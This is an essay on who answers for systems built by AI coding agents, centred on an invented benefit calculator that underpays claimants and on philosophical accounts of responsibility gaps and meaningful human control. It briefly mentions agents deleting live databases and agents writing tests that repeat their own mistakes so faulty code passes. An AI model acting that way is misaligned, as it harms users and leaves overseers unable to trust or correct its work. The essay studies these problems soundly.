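# Human responsibility for systems built by AI agents

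## What it means to answer for a system an agent built

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, planning and using tools, with little human direction at each step. Programmers now give agents whole pieces of work, such as a new feature, a repair or sometimes an entire application. An AI-built system is one whose design or code came largely from AI agents, whether or not it contains any AI when it runs. A payroll program that an agent wrote, for example, may do only ordinary arithmetic. People still depend on it, and if it pays them the wrong amount, they will want somebody to explain the error, correct it and perhaps compensate them. The obvious people to ask are those who commissioned and approved the program, but they may not have read it and may not understand it.

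Agents already write a great deal of code. According to *Octoverse* (2026), the annual report of GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform, agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the platform's pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. (A pull request is a proposed change to a body of code, submitted for review before it is merged.) *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the figure is a minimum, because it covers only agents GitHub could detect, and that it does not measure lines of code. The share can be higher within a single company. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) cites Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, who wrote in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it.

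### From a stated goal to a running system

The work starts when a person states a goal in plain language. The goal may be one sentence or forty pages long. That person usually acts for the principal, the person or body that sets the agent's task and on whose behalf it works. In a firm or public office, the principal is the institution, and an employee writes the goal. Many projects also keep standing instructions for agents in a configuration file in the repository, which stores the project's code and its history.

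The agent then reads the existing code, makes a plan, writes new code, runs it and revises. No statement of a goal settles everything, so the agent has to decide the rest, such as how to round a sum, what to do about a missing date, or which of two readings of a rule to follow. Human programmers fill gaps in the same way, but a difference appears when someone later asks the reason for a choice.

A test is a small program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the output with the answer the test's author expected. Passing a test is therefore evidence only about the cases somebody thought to include, as Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. Agents often write the tests as well as the code. Jarmak warns that such tests can repeat the assumptions that made the code wrong, in which case the faulty code will pass.

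Once the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request. The reviewer, who may be a person or another agent, sees a diff (the lines added and removed) and any summary that came with it. Review has become the slow part of the process. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that agents raised coding productivity, but reviews took longer and more of the changes needed revision.

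Then someone approves the change and merges it into the main body of code. Whether a person must do this depends on the product. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, compared the documentation of four agentic coding tools. Two require a person to take part at the merge, one lets an agent approve changes below a set level of risk, and one only offers advice on the matter. After the merge, the organisation releases the new version and people begin to rely on it.

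Agents do much of the later upkeep too. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for changes that repaired merged agent pull requests in popular open-source projects within 30 days of the merge. Of the 263 verified repairs, the same agent opened 69.6% and a person opened 27.4%. "The same agent" here means the same product, such as OpenAI's Codex, and not the same session, so the repair need not draw on anything from the original work. The data end in July 2025, when agents were much weaker, and the human share may well have shrunk since. After a few years of such upkeep, a system can contain code from hundreds of sessions, each approved by a different person or by no one.

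### What an agent leaves behind

An agent can do harm while it runs. If it has access to a company's servers, it may delete a database halfway through a task or send a customer's file to the wrong address. Answering for such harm is largely a matter of supervision: who was watching, what the agent had permission to do, and whether anyone could have stopped it in time.

An agent can also finish its task without incident and leave a fault in what it made. Answering for that fault is a different problem because the harm begins after the agent has stopped and recurs whenever someone uses the program, so switching the agent off doesn't prevent it. But finished code doesn't change while someone reviews it. Before release, a person can read any line, run the code on a thousand cases and send it back, which nobody can do with an agent in mid-task. In principle, then, the people who approve an AI-built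 system have a better chance to exercise control than the people who supervise a running agent, and they can less easily claim that events moved too fast for them to act.

People who answer for a system an agent built have no colleague to question about it. *Agentic process evidence* describes review and approval as controls that developed around a human author who stayed with the change and could explain it afterwards. When an agent's session ends, no such author remains. People can open a new session and ask why the code does what it does, and the reply may be intelligent and even correct. But unless someone kept the log of the original work, the reply will be a guess from the code, much like an outside consultant's.

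### A housing-benefit calculator

In this invented case, a city wants a new program to calculate its housing benefit, which depends on the claimant's income. The policy lead, who is in charge of the benefit rules, describes what the program should do. The commissioning engineer turns the description into instructions for an agent, which the city rents from a tool vendor. Under the rules, the city must average irregular income over the last three months. The instructions do not mention this, because the policy lead took it for granted and the commissioning engineer did not know about it.

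The agent averages irregular income over twelve months. It also writes the tests using the same twelve-month average, so they pass. A reviewing agent approves the code as well. The engineer receives a 2,300-line pull request, sees that the tests passed, and approves it. The city releases the calculator, and the underpayments are discovered seven months later.

The fault underpays people whose income has just dropped sharply. Suppose the full benefit is £700 a month and the city takes off 50p for every pound of income above £500. A claimant earned £1,500 a month for nine months, then £600 a month for three after work ran short. Her three-month average is £600, so she should receive £650. The calculator uses her twelve-month average, £1,275, and pays her £312.50. A claimant with a steady wage gets the right amount because his two averages are equal, and one whose earnings have recently gone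 up gets too much. The fault would not show up in most of the cases a busy tester would think to try, and a study with a 30-day window, like the one by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, would have counted this pull request as sound.

None of the people involved decided on twelve months. They didn't type the number, consider the alternative or know that a choice was being made. Yet the choice determines how much money a poor household has for rent, and the city would have treated it as a policy decision if a civil servant had made it.

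### Kinds of responsibility

The word "responsible" covers several relations, and a person who makes something alone tends to have all of them to it. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that the notion overlaps considerably with accountability, liability and blameworthiness. When an AI agent builds a system, a person can have some of these relations to it without the others, so the terms need defining.

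In the broad sense, a person or organization is responsible for an outcome or task when their connection to it makes it fitting to expect something of them. Responsibility can concern the past (who was at fault) or the future (who must now make sure things go well). The remaining terms have narrower meanings.

Culpability means being open to blame for a wrong because of what one intended, knew or controlled. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists three conditions that most philosophical accounts share: a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. The engineer who approved the calculator meets the causal condition, since it would not have been released without that approval. The engineer may not meet the knowledge condition. The engineer didn't know about the twelve months, and it is debatable whether someone with 2,300 lines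 to review and no training in benefit law should have. Whether the engineer was free to act otherwise depends on facts about the office, such as whether an engineer there could hold up a release for a week without repercussions.

A person is answerable for what happened when others can legitimately demand that they explain and justify it, whether or not they are to blame. The engineer who commissioned the system is answerable for the instructions even if any competent engineer would have written the same ones.

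Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone or bear a penalty, and it may exist without fault. The city could owe arrears to every underpaid claimant even though none of its employees was careless. The tool vendor has probably tried to avoid liability through its contract. In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) observes that in practice terms of service determine who is accountable for what these tools produce. Farrag and Saber found that the terms of Cursor, one such tool, make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion before using it.

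Authorship means having made a work, and it brings credit for the work and an expectation that the author will vouch for it. The city's repository might list the commissioning engineer as the author of the calculator, or the agent, or both. Jarmak separates who contributed the code from who answers for accepting and deploying it, which seems right. Listing the agent as author may be accurate, but it leaves the claimant with nobody to write to.

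These problems are not unique to agents. Philosophers speak of the problem of many hands when so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who was responsible for what. The standard example in *Computing and Moral Responsibility* is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s because of software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and slack follow-up of accident reports. People made each of the bad decisions behind those overdoses, but no person made the decisive one in the housing case. Some philosophers would therefore see the housing case as a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone ought to be responsible although nobody meets the conditions for being so. Even if they are right that nobody is to blame, answerability requires less than blame does, and a city can arrange in advance for someone to be answerable.

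### Three questions to ask of any such system

One can largely tell whether the arrangement has worked by asking whether a named person answers for the system, whether an outsider can reconstruct the decision that caused a problem, and whether the named person can give reasons for that decision from their own understanding.

The city does identify who approved the code, because the pull request records the engineer's name with a date and time. This is useful, and organisations do fail at it. Jarmak notes that a shared credential can erase the identity of whoever acted. But if the platform requires a human click to merge, there will always be a name, and the click will look the same whether the engineer spent two days or two minutes on the code.

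The city can't fully reconstruct how the error happened, although it may not notice this at first. An investigator can use the repository's history to find out in an afternoon which change introduced the twelve-month average and when, but the history doesn't include the reason. The agent may never have found the three-month rule, or it may have misread the rule or followed the practice of the many programs that calculate income by the year. Without knowing the reason, the city can correct the number but has little idea what else to check. If the agent misread the regulations, every other rule it took from them is suspect. If the instructions had a gap, the city should look for more gaps.

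The approving engineer cannot answer the question about understanding. If asked why the calculator uses twelve months, the engineer can say only that the tests passed and the reviewing agent raised no objection. Those are honest reasons for approving the pull request, but they don't explain the choice of twelve months.

A reasonable standard would require the named person to understand the choices that matter to the people affected, including the period over which a city averages income. It wouldn't require them to understand every line, which no one who signs off on a large program has ever done. Managers approved the work of human programmers for decades without reading it, but they could pass a question down to the programmer who had made the choice and could defend it or admit the mistake, so someone understood the choice even if the manager didn't.

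The second and third questions can also have different answers. A complete log of the agent's work would let an outsider reconstruct the decision even if the approving engineer still did not understand it. Conversely, an engineer who knew benefit law well might have had excellent reasons for every choice in the calculator but written none of them down, so that they would be unavailable once the engineer changed jobs. In the city's case, the policy lead would have recognised immediately that twelve months was wrong but never saw the code, while the approving engineer saw the code but did not know the rule.

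## The argument that nobody is responsible

Everyone involved in the housing-benefit calculator has an excuse. The tool vendor, for example, had no reason to know the city's rules. If all these excuses are valid, nobody is to blame for the wrong the underpaid claimant suffered.

The best-known argument for this kind of conclusion comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). The article was obscure when it appeared, but researchers now debate it widely (The Irish Times, 2023). Its argument concerns machines that learn, so it may not apply to the calculator, which does not learn.

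### The premises

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it.
2. The makers and operators of machines that learn in use cannot, even in principle, predict what those machines will do.
3. It is therefore unjust to hold them responsible for it.
4. Society will not give the machines up, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.
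5. There will therefore be more and more harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

This problem doesn't arise with ordinary machines. The manufacturer specifies in the manual what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it accordingly takes over control and responsibility from the manufacturer. We blame a person who burns down the house with a candle, but we blame the manufacturer if the candle explodes.

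One of Matthias's cases is an office lift that learns traffic patterns and adjusts itself to shorten waiting times. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting causes a considerable financial loss. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own settings since installation. Its engineers may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but they can't predict from this what the lift will do on a given afternoon. In a footnote, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He treats this as a separate matter, though several of his critics base their whole reply on it.

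Lifts also provide an argument against him. A century ago they had human operators, and AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* points out that nobody complained of a responsibility gap when the operators were no longer needed. Accountability moved to other people. The comparison is only partly fair, because those lifts followed fixed instructions and their makers could predict exactly what they would do.

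### How the programmer loses control

Matthias supports the second premise with a history of programming in which each technique takes something away from the programmer. A programmer who writes in an ordinary language such as C enters every statement and can explain how the program works. Another person can check the explanation, and either of them can find and fix an error. Matthias thinks it is right to hold this programmer responsible for whatever the program does wrong.

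An expert system is a store of facts and rules from which a computer draws conclusions. Its programmer no longer controls the order in which the computer applies the rules, but can still read each rule and correct a bad one. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large table of numerical weights instead of readable rules, so its makers can find out what it will do only by trying it on examples.

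Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, can also remove the distinction between training and use. The lift has to make mistakes to improve, so its makers must permit errors they would otherwise remove. In genetic programming, a computer generates many candidate programs, keeps and recombines the most successful, and repeats this until one does the job. Matthias describes the result as an additional layer of machine-generated code between the programmer and the product. Programs and robots that move about on their own act where their makers can't see them, so the makers may learn of a fault much later.

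In this history, programmers gradually lose control, yet the conclusion is that nobody is responsible. A reader could accept every step and conclude only that programmers are less responsible than they used to be.

### Many hands

The problem of many hands arises in large organisations whether or not they use machine learning. Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), described it among the officials of modern states, and Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, later took it up in his work on complex organisations.

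Philosophers disagree about whether harm caused by many people can leave a real gap in responsibility. In March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, and nearly 200 people died. A crew member had gone to sleep with the doors open, and nobody had checked them. The handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that several people were morally responsible for the deaths, and that the only difficulty is working out who was responsible for what, and to what degree. The philosopher Philip Pettit, quoted in Da Silva's *Responsibility Gaps* (2024), emphasizes that although the inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, the courts could not find individuals whose faults seemed serious enough to match the disaster.

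Da Silva defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility we can attribute under leading theories and how much we strongly intuit that someone should bear. A gap can therefore exist even when several people are partly responsible. This definition fits the housing case, where the engineer's lapse was small but the loss to claimants was large.

People can also produce an outcome that none of them chose. Da Silva recounts a case in which three members of an employee-owned firm vote on a pay cut to finance safety measures. The cut goes ahead only if a majority accepts each of three points. Suppose each member accepts two points and rejects a different one. Every point then passes by two votes to one, and the firm imposes a pay cut that all three members opposed. The case involves no computer, and each member can cite their voting record in their defence.

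Even so, two common excuses fail, as Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility*. The first is the engineer's claim that any colleague would have approved a pull request that had passed its tests. This may well be true, but if it excused the engineer it would also excuse every colleague, and nobody could be responsible for anything that several people were willing to do. The second is ignorance, which does not excuse someone who was negligent in not knowing. An executive can be responsible without having foreseen the particular mistake, provided that they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. Thompson still thinks that the harm is often greater than the individuals can fairly be blamed for, even when all their faults are added together. He would therefore have organisations appoint people to find and correct defects in the structure, so that someone can be held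 responsible next time.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that the debate has conflated several problems and that learning is only one of their causes.

The culpability gap, the one that concerned Matthias, arises when everyone who contributed to a wrong has a legitimate excuse. AI can create such excuses by making outcomes harder to predict and control, and by adding people and companies to the chain. The housing case would have a culpability gap if nobody could reasonably have expected the engineer to spot the twelve months or the policy lead to mention the three months.

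People ordinarily owe one another an explanation of their reasons, and a moral accountability gap exists when they can no longer give one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's example is a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis to a patient because it came from an opaque program. They also blame the gap on long chains of decisions and on workplaces where people have no occasion to explain themselves. The engineer similarly cannot give a reason for the twelve months. The calculator is perfectly legible, but no person ever had a reason for the choice.

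Public accountability is the duty of public bodies to explain their conduct to a forum that can question and judge them. The gap in it arises when a computer system replaces caseworkers and many of their judgements pass to programmers and data analysts, often at private firms, whose work the public seldom sees. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's account of American states whose contractors could not or would not explain failures in welfare systems. A caseworker who averaged a claimant's income by hand could be questioned about it at a hearing, but an engineer sent by the city could only describe the code.

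Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals. There is a gap when the people who design or use a system don't recognise this duty, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. The policy lead may have regarded the code as the engineer's business, while the engineer regarded the rules as the policy lead's. If so, neither would have thought of sitting down together for an hour with the regulations and a few sample claimants. This gap would have been the easiest for the city to close, and closing it would probably have prevented the harm.

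Da Silva objects that the list puts different problems under one name. A good explanation of what went wrong may satisfy the public and still leave nobody to blame. That seems right, and strictly only the culpability gap is a responsibility gap. The two accountability gaps are failures of answerability. But the differences between the problems are also a reason to keep the list. Without it, a city that publishes a frank report on the calculator may believe it has dealt with all of them.

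### Those who deny the gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias a fatalist because he presents the gap as new and intractable. They also call Robert Sparrow, who extended the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007, a fatalist. Deflationists hold that the gap is neither new nor much of a problem.

Simpson and Müller (2015) are the most careful deflationists. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, they reply to Sparrow with the example of a bridge. Engineers build a bridge to a tolerance level, meaning the degree of reliability it ought to have given the costs, the benefits and who bears the risk. If it collapses under conditions it should have withstood, at least one of the engineer, the inspector and the user is responsible. But if it collapses after rainfall expected once in 300 years, and making it strong enough for that would have wasted money needed elsewhere, nobody is to blame for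 the deaths. Someone may still owe compensation without being to blame. For example, a company that sells a malaria drug with a known, rare and acceptable side effect may owe something to the patients who suffer it.

Simpson and Müller are right that not every harm needs a culprit. No city can promise a calculator without errors, and looking for someone to punish after each error would mostly teach staff to hide them. But the twelve-month average, unlike a 300-year flood, was a failure inside the tolerance level, because the three-month rule was in the city's own regulations and applying it to people with irregular incomes was part of the calculator's ordinary work. By Simpson and Müller's own account, somebody is responsible for such a failure.

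Simpson and Müller also discuss how risk is distributed, which an overall error rate would hide. Suppose 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, so that 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everybody's risk and leaves 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11 by cutting the risk to 19 million people almost to nothing, but it raises the risk to the remaining million to 1 in 100,000. Simpson and Müller accept that the second policy is objectionable because it makes some people worse off for the sake of others. A benefit calculator could likewise make fewer mistakes than the caseworkers it replaced and still be unacceptable if the mistakes fell mainly on people who had just lost work.

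Someone has to decide how much of this risk is tolerable. Simpson and Müller require the risk to be as low as is technologically feasible, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that this standard leaves the decision to engineers, who may sincerely believe they did all that anyone could expect. This worry is serious for a benefits office, where the acceptable size of an error in someone's rent is a policy question.

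*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* disputes the first premise instead. Its example is a driver who knows that he has epilepsy, drives anyway, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. He had no control of the car during the seizure, but the chapter holds him responsible because he knew the risk and chose to take it. Anyone who uses an autonomous system is in a similar position if they foresaw, or should have foreseen, the kind of harm it might do. *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023) similarly concludes that nobody is to blame for some harms, and that designers, manufacturers or regulators can be blamed indirectly for the rest.

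Whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how broadly one describes it. Nobody at the city foresaw the twelve-month average, though anyone there could have foreseen that something might go wrong. That is true of any project, so it can't be enough for blame. Thompson's standard is whether mistakes of that kind were probable, which is a sensible middle ground. Agents fill gaps in their instructions, and benefit rules have many details that experts forget to mention, so a manager who knew both facts should have expected the agent to get some unstated rule wrong.

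### A difficulty in finding out

Some philosophers think the difficulty lies in identifying who is responsible, or in dealing with how many people are. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* distinguishes not knowing who is responsible from there being nobody who is. Its example is a pedestrian who steps in chewing gum and cannot tell who dropped it, though somebody did and is at fault. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes revising the concept of a responsibility gap and keeping the name "epistemic responsibility gap" for the challenge of identifying who is to blame. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener goes further and argues that many people are responsible. After a crash by a self-driving vehicle, one could demand an answer from the software engineers, the testers, the compliance officers, the interface designers and the user. Kiener means answerability,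 which in his view doesn't require fault, and he thinks the hard part is dealing with so many answerable people in practice.

These writers are right that having many contributors is no evidence that nobody is responsible. Official inquiries often make this mistake. But the housing case is quite different from the chewing gum case, because the city already has the contributors' names, and none of those people understood why the calculator used twelve months.

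### Technical and legal remedies

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci regard explainability, an engineer's natural response, as useful but neither sufficient nor necessary. They call treating such a tool as the whole answer technical solutionism. Explainability may not be enough because experts may be able to understand a very complex system only "after the fact", with plenty of time, which doesn't help the people who had to decide beforehand. Nor is it always needed, since a commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon can be culpable for the deaths it causes without being able to explain how it works.

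Legal solutionism makes a similar mistake about compensation. Paying victims without proof of fault gets money to them quickly, which matters a great deal to a claimant behind on the rent. Suppose she claimed on the day the calculator went live and kept earning £600 a month. Her shortfall was £337.50 in the first month and shrank by £37.50 every month as her better-paid months dropped out of the average. She lost £1,575 over seven monthly payments. The city can repay that without finding out which other rules the agent misread, and for an institution with a large budget, such payments may cost less than investigating.

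*Closing the Responsibility Gap* suggests that when nobody seems responsible, responsibility should be assigned based on who had control beforehand and who expected to benefit. That would point to the city, which set up the process and hoped it would save money. This is an attractive rule for deciding who must pay or answer for what happened, but it can't show that any particular person deserves blame.

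### Does the argument cover finished code?

The second premise, that nobody can predict the machine, is the one that fits AI-built systems badly. The calculator is ordinary code. It doesn't learn from claimants, it always gives the same answer for the same figures, and any programmer who looks can find the line that divides by twelve. Matthias himself accepted that people can inspect and correct such programs, and he saw no responsibility gap in them.

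The agent that wrote the calculator, by contrast, runs on a neural network, and nobody could have predicted exactly what it would write. Given the same instructions on another day, it might have chosen three months. Agents resemble genetic programming in this respect, which left Matthias's designer with code nobody had written. In *Moral responsibility for computationally designed products*, Douglas, Howard and Lacey (2021) saw the same risk in algorithms that design physical products, because the human designers may stop believing they are wholly responsible for flaws.

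But the city doesn't have to predict the agent, because it decides whether to release the calculator after the agent has finished. By then the choice of twelve months is already a number in a file. The engineer needs to know what this program does, and can find out by reading it and running it on a few claimants with uneven incomes. In practice, the engineer may still not understand it. A long pull request and an unfamiliar body of law can be real excuses for an engineer, but they are much weaker excuses for whoever arranged the work that way.

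Matthias would probably answer that supervision can be impossible for economic reasons too. His example is a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without a pathologist. He says it makes no sense to require a pathologist to check its results, because nobody would need the machine if a pathologist were available. A city that hired people to study every line an agent wrote would likewise lose much of what it saved by using the agent. But the city, unlike those rural areas, already employs someone qualified to check, a policy lead who knows the three-month rule. Checking the few choices that decide what claimants receive would take a small part of the time that writing the program used to take. An article on AIhub similarly argues that when agents delete a company's live systems, blaming "autonomous behavior" stops the inquiry before it reaches the people who granted the permissions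 and authorised the deployment.

Agent-written code still differs from the old arrangement that Matthias describes, in which the person who entered every statement could also explain the program, because they came to understand it by writing it. When an agent writes readable code, someone has to acquire that understanding separately, and it is easy to skip this when the tests have passed.

Johannes Himmelreich's stricter test, as Da Silva reports it, gives the same result. Under this test, there is a responsibility gap if and only if a merely minimal agent does something, no one is responsible for it, and a human who had done it would have been responsible. A human programmer who picked twelve months without checking the regulations would bear some responsibility. If the software counts as a minimal agent, then, there is a gap only if no one is responsible now. The people who could have checked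 before release, and should have known that such a mistake was likely, are reasonable candidates. Their combined fault may still look small beside the harm, and to that extent Da Silva's mismatch remains.

### Where the code outruns its readers

This reply to Matthias works well for 2,300 lines of arithmetic but becomes less convincing as the code grows. A person can read any line of a ten-million-line system, but nobody can hold the whole in mind, and the fault may lie in how two distant parts affect each other. Testing doesn't make up for this. If a benefit system used 60 yes-or-no facts about a household, there would be more than a billion billion combinations, and a computer checking a million per second would need over 36,000 years. A formal proof can cover all the cases at once, but it shows only that the code meets a written specification, and the city's specification left out the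 three-month rule.

Enormous programs existed before agents did, but organisations divided them up so that someone knew each part well, in most cases. If agents write all the parts, a firm can end up with a system that nobody understands any part of, even though all of it is readable. It would still be true that people could in principle have understood it, but this would not help much in assigning blame, because no individual could have done so in the time available. Blame would have to rest on the earlier decision to let the system grow that way.

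Frequent change causes a different difficulty, because when agents repair the code and approve small changes themselves, the calculator that a careful engineer studied on Monday may not be the one that pays claimants on Friday. This resembles Matthias's lift, whose makers could not vouch for it because it had changed since they last examined it. But each version of the calculator is fixed while it runs, and each change is a separate diff that someone can read, delay or reverse. The city can slow the changes to a pace its staff can follow, and if it chooses not to, it has given up control it could have kept. The city would have a better excuse if it could not slow the changes, for instance because attackers were exploiting a flaw and the repair could not wait for someone to read it.

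The original argument is strongest when the product contains a learned model. Suppose the city wants the calculator to read bank statements and estimate irregular earnings, and the agent adds a neural network to do so. Nobody can read the network's weights the way they would read a rule. If the network stays fixed after release, staff can at least test it on thousands of old statements before relying on it, though they may miss a statement that it misreads. If it keeps learning from new claims, even those tests go out of date, and the city is in the same position as the lift manufacturer. But people can still read the line of code that calls the network and see the decision to put it there. An agent may make that decision unasked when a plain rule would have worked, and this is the most important thing for a reviewer to notice in the pull request.

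## Meaningful human control: the tracking and tracing conditions

The argument for blaming the city is that it had control over the calculator, or could have kept it. But the engineer who merged the code also had some control, and it did not protect the claimants. Meaningful human control is control sufficient for people to be morally responsible for what a system does, but it is hard to say what such control consists of.

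### A phrase from the weapons debate

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention after launch. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 on British weapons. By 2014 it was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Supporters and critics could both accept the phrase, perhaps because nobody had settled what it meant. Liu and Xu find that it still has no generally accepted definition.

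Some critics insisted that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while a defender of existing practice thought it enough for commanders to follow NATO's targeting procedures before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argued that nobody could judge such proposals without a theory of control, and offered one. They held that a person can control an outcome from far away and long beforehand, and that being present is not enough. Somebody whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on is "in the loop", but has too little information and too few options to control much. An engineer who merges any code that passes its tests is in nearly the same position.

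### Guidance control

Their theory adapts an account of ordinary human action by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people can be responsible for what they do even if prior causes fully explain it. Responsibility depends on the mechanism, meaning the process of deciding that led to the action. A person has guidance control over an action when the mechanism responds to reasons and is the person's own.

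A person's decision-making mechanism responds to reasons if, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, it would lead them to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to act on it. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a stranger in trouble on the street and know they ought to go out and help, yet be unable to leave the house. Their decision-making mechanism does not respond to a reason they fully accept, so it would be wrong to blame them for not helping.

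The mechanism is a person's own if they have taken responsibility for it. To do so, they must believe, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may judge them morally for those effects. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because they knew they were relying on a coin toss. A brainwashed person may respond very well to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's.

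Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the mechanism to include machines. If a commander acts through a drone, the drone is part of how the commander's decisions turn into actions, so the requirements of responsiveness to reasons and ownership can apply to the whole system. Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, and ownership becomes the tracing condition.

### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to define responsiveness precisely. In one of their examples, a viewer watching Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final leaves to get coffee, comes back to see Federer serving for the match, switches off the television and concludes that Federer has won. But rain has stopped play, and the BBC is showing the previous year's final, which Federer also won. Play later resumes, and Federer wins again. The viewer's belief is true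 and justified, but it isn't knowledge.

Nozick can explain why. For a person to know something, it must be true and they must believe it, and two further statements must hold:

- If it were not true, the person would not believe it.
- If it were true, the person would believe it.

The viewer fails the first of these, since they would have believed Federer had won even if he had lost. Both statements are about what would happen if things were different, so a record of correct answers is not enough to establish them.

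The tracking condition requires a system under meaningful human control to respond demonstrably to the relevant facts and to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software separate people from the system's effects. If those facts or reasons were different, the system's behaviour would change appropriately. The response need not be perfect, and how reliable it has to be depends on what the system is for.

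A well-known image classifier shows how a system can give right answers and still fail. It was trained to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies, and it did well on new pictures. But most of the wolves in its training photographs were standing in snow, and it relied on the snow to identify them. It would have labeled a husky in a snowy field as a wolf.

The benefit calculator has the same kind of fault, because it uses the wrong average but still gets the right answer when a claimant's wage is steady. If a claimant earns £1,500 a month for years and then £600 for one month, her benefit should rise from £200 to £350 under the city's rule. The calculator raises it by only a quarter of that amount, to £237.50.

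We can test whether the agent responded to reasons in the same way. Suppose the city's rule had been six months, or one month, instead of three. If the agent never found the regulations, it would presumably still have written twelve months, so its choice did not track the city's reasons at all. If it found the rule and misread it, a different rule might well have led to different code, so the failure was less complete.

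After release, ordinary code can't respond to new reasons by itself. If the council voted to average income over one month, the calculator would keep dividing by twelve until someone changed it. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the people who operate a machine as part of the system, so tracking for such software depends largely on how quickly and correctly an office amends its programs. People can also improve tracking by keeping a system away from cases it handles badly. Automated cars that are unsafe around cyclists could have separate lanes, and the city could have sent every claimant with irregular income to a caseworker.

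A system can meet the tracking condition and still be used wrongly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it in an unlawful attack to gain an advantage. The weapon tracks her bad reasons, and she is plainly culpable. Likewise, a city that told its agent to average over twelve months in order to save money would have had control of its calculator.

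### Tracing

A drunk driver who causes a crash may have been incapable of driving properly at the time. As with the driver who had epilepsy, responsibility traces back to an earlier choice, here the choice to drink knowing they would drive. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

Responsibility for what happens with a complex machine can be traced to many people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots, who normally defer to an automatic collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. A pilot ought to check beforehand, personally or through others, that the cockpit will allow them to do what they should. If they neglect this and later can't prevent a collision, they may be responsible for it. But pilots have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and responsibility may lie with any of these who failed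 in their work. Designers also have a duty not to make the pilot's checks impossible or unduly difficult. The same duty should apply to anyone who arranges for an engineer to receive 2,300 lines of code at once, with no explanation of the choices in them.

The tracing condition requires at least one person among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system who meets both of these requirements:

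- (a) The person "understands or is in the position to understand" what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world.
- (b) The person understands, or is in the position to understand, that others may legitimately react to them morally because of those effects and their own role.

Traceability means having records that link a system to people and decisions. The tracing condition requires more than this, so the city's record of who approved the pull request is not enough to meet it.

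### Two halves in different heads

The same person must meet (a) and (b) at the same time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven show why this matters with a weapon whose programmers are well aware of its limits. The programmers don't feel responsible for its use because they assume that the military commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders accept that those decisions are theirs, but they have too little training or experience with the weapon and overestimate it. Nobody intends to misuse the weapon, and the programmers know its limits, but there is still a responsibility gap because no single person meets the tracing condition.

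The housing case can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the engineer and the head of the benefits service both accept responsibility for the calculator, while the others leave it to them.

| Person | What they understood | What they missed | Did they expect to answer for the payments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's developers | Agents fill gaps in instructions, and their tests can repeat their mistakes | The city's benefit rules | No, they left checking to the customer |
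| Policy lead | The three-month rule and what an error would do to claimants | What the code did | No, they thought of the code as the engineer's business |
| Commissioning engineer | How to read the code | The three-month rule and how little the tests proved | Yes, as the person who approved it |
| Head of the benefits service | How many households depended on the payments | The code and the habits of agents | Yes, to the council and the public |

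Together, these people knew enough to prevent the harm. The vendor's developers resemble the programmers, and the engineer resembles the commanders. Naming one of the four the "accountable owner" would change only the last column.

The policy lead is probably the easiest person to bring up to the standard. Requirement (a) concerns what the system can do and its effects, and the policy lead could have learned a good deal about both from a few sample claimants, without reading any code. The city would also have had to make clear that the policy lead would answer for the results.

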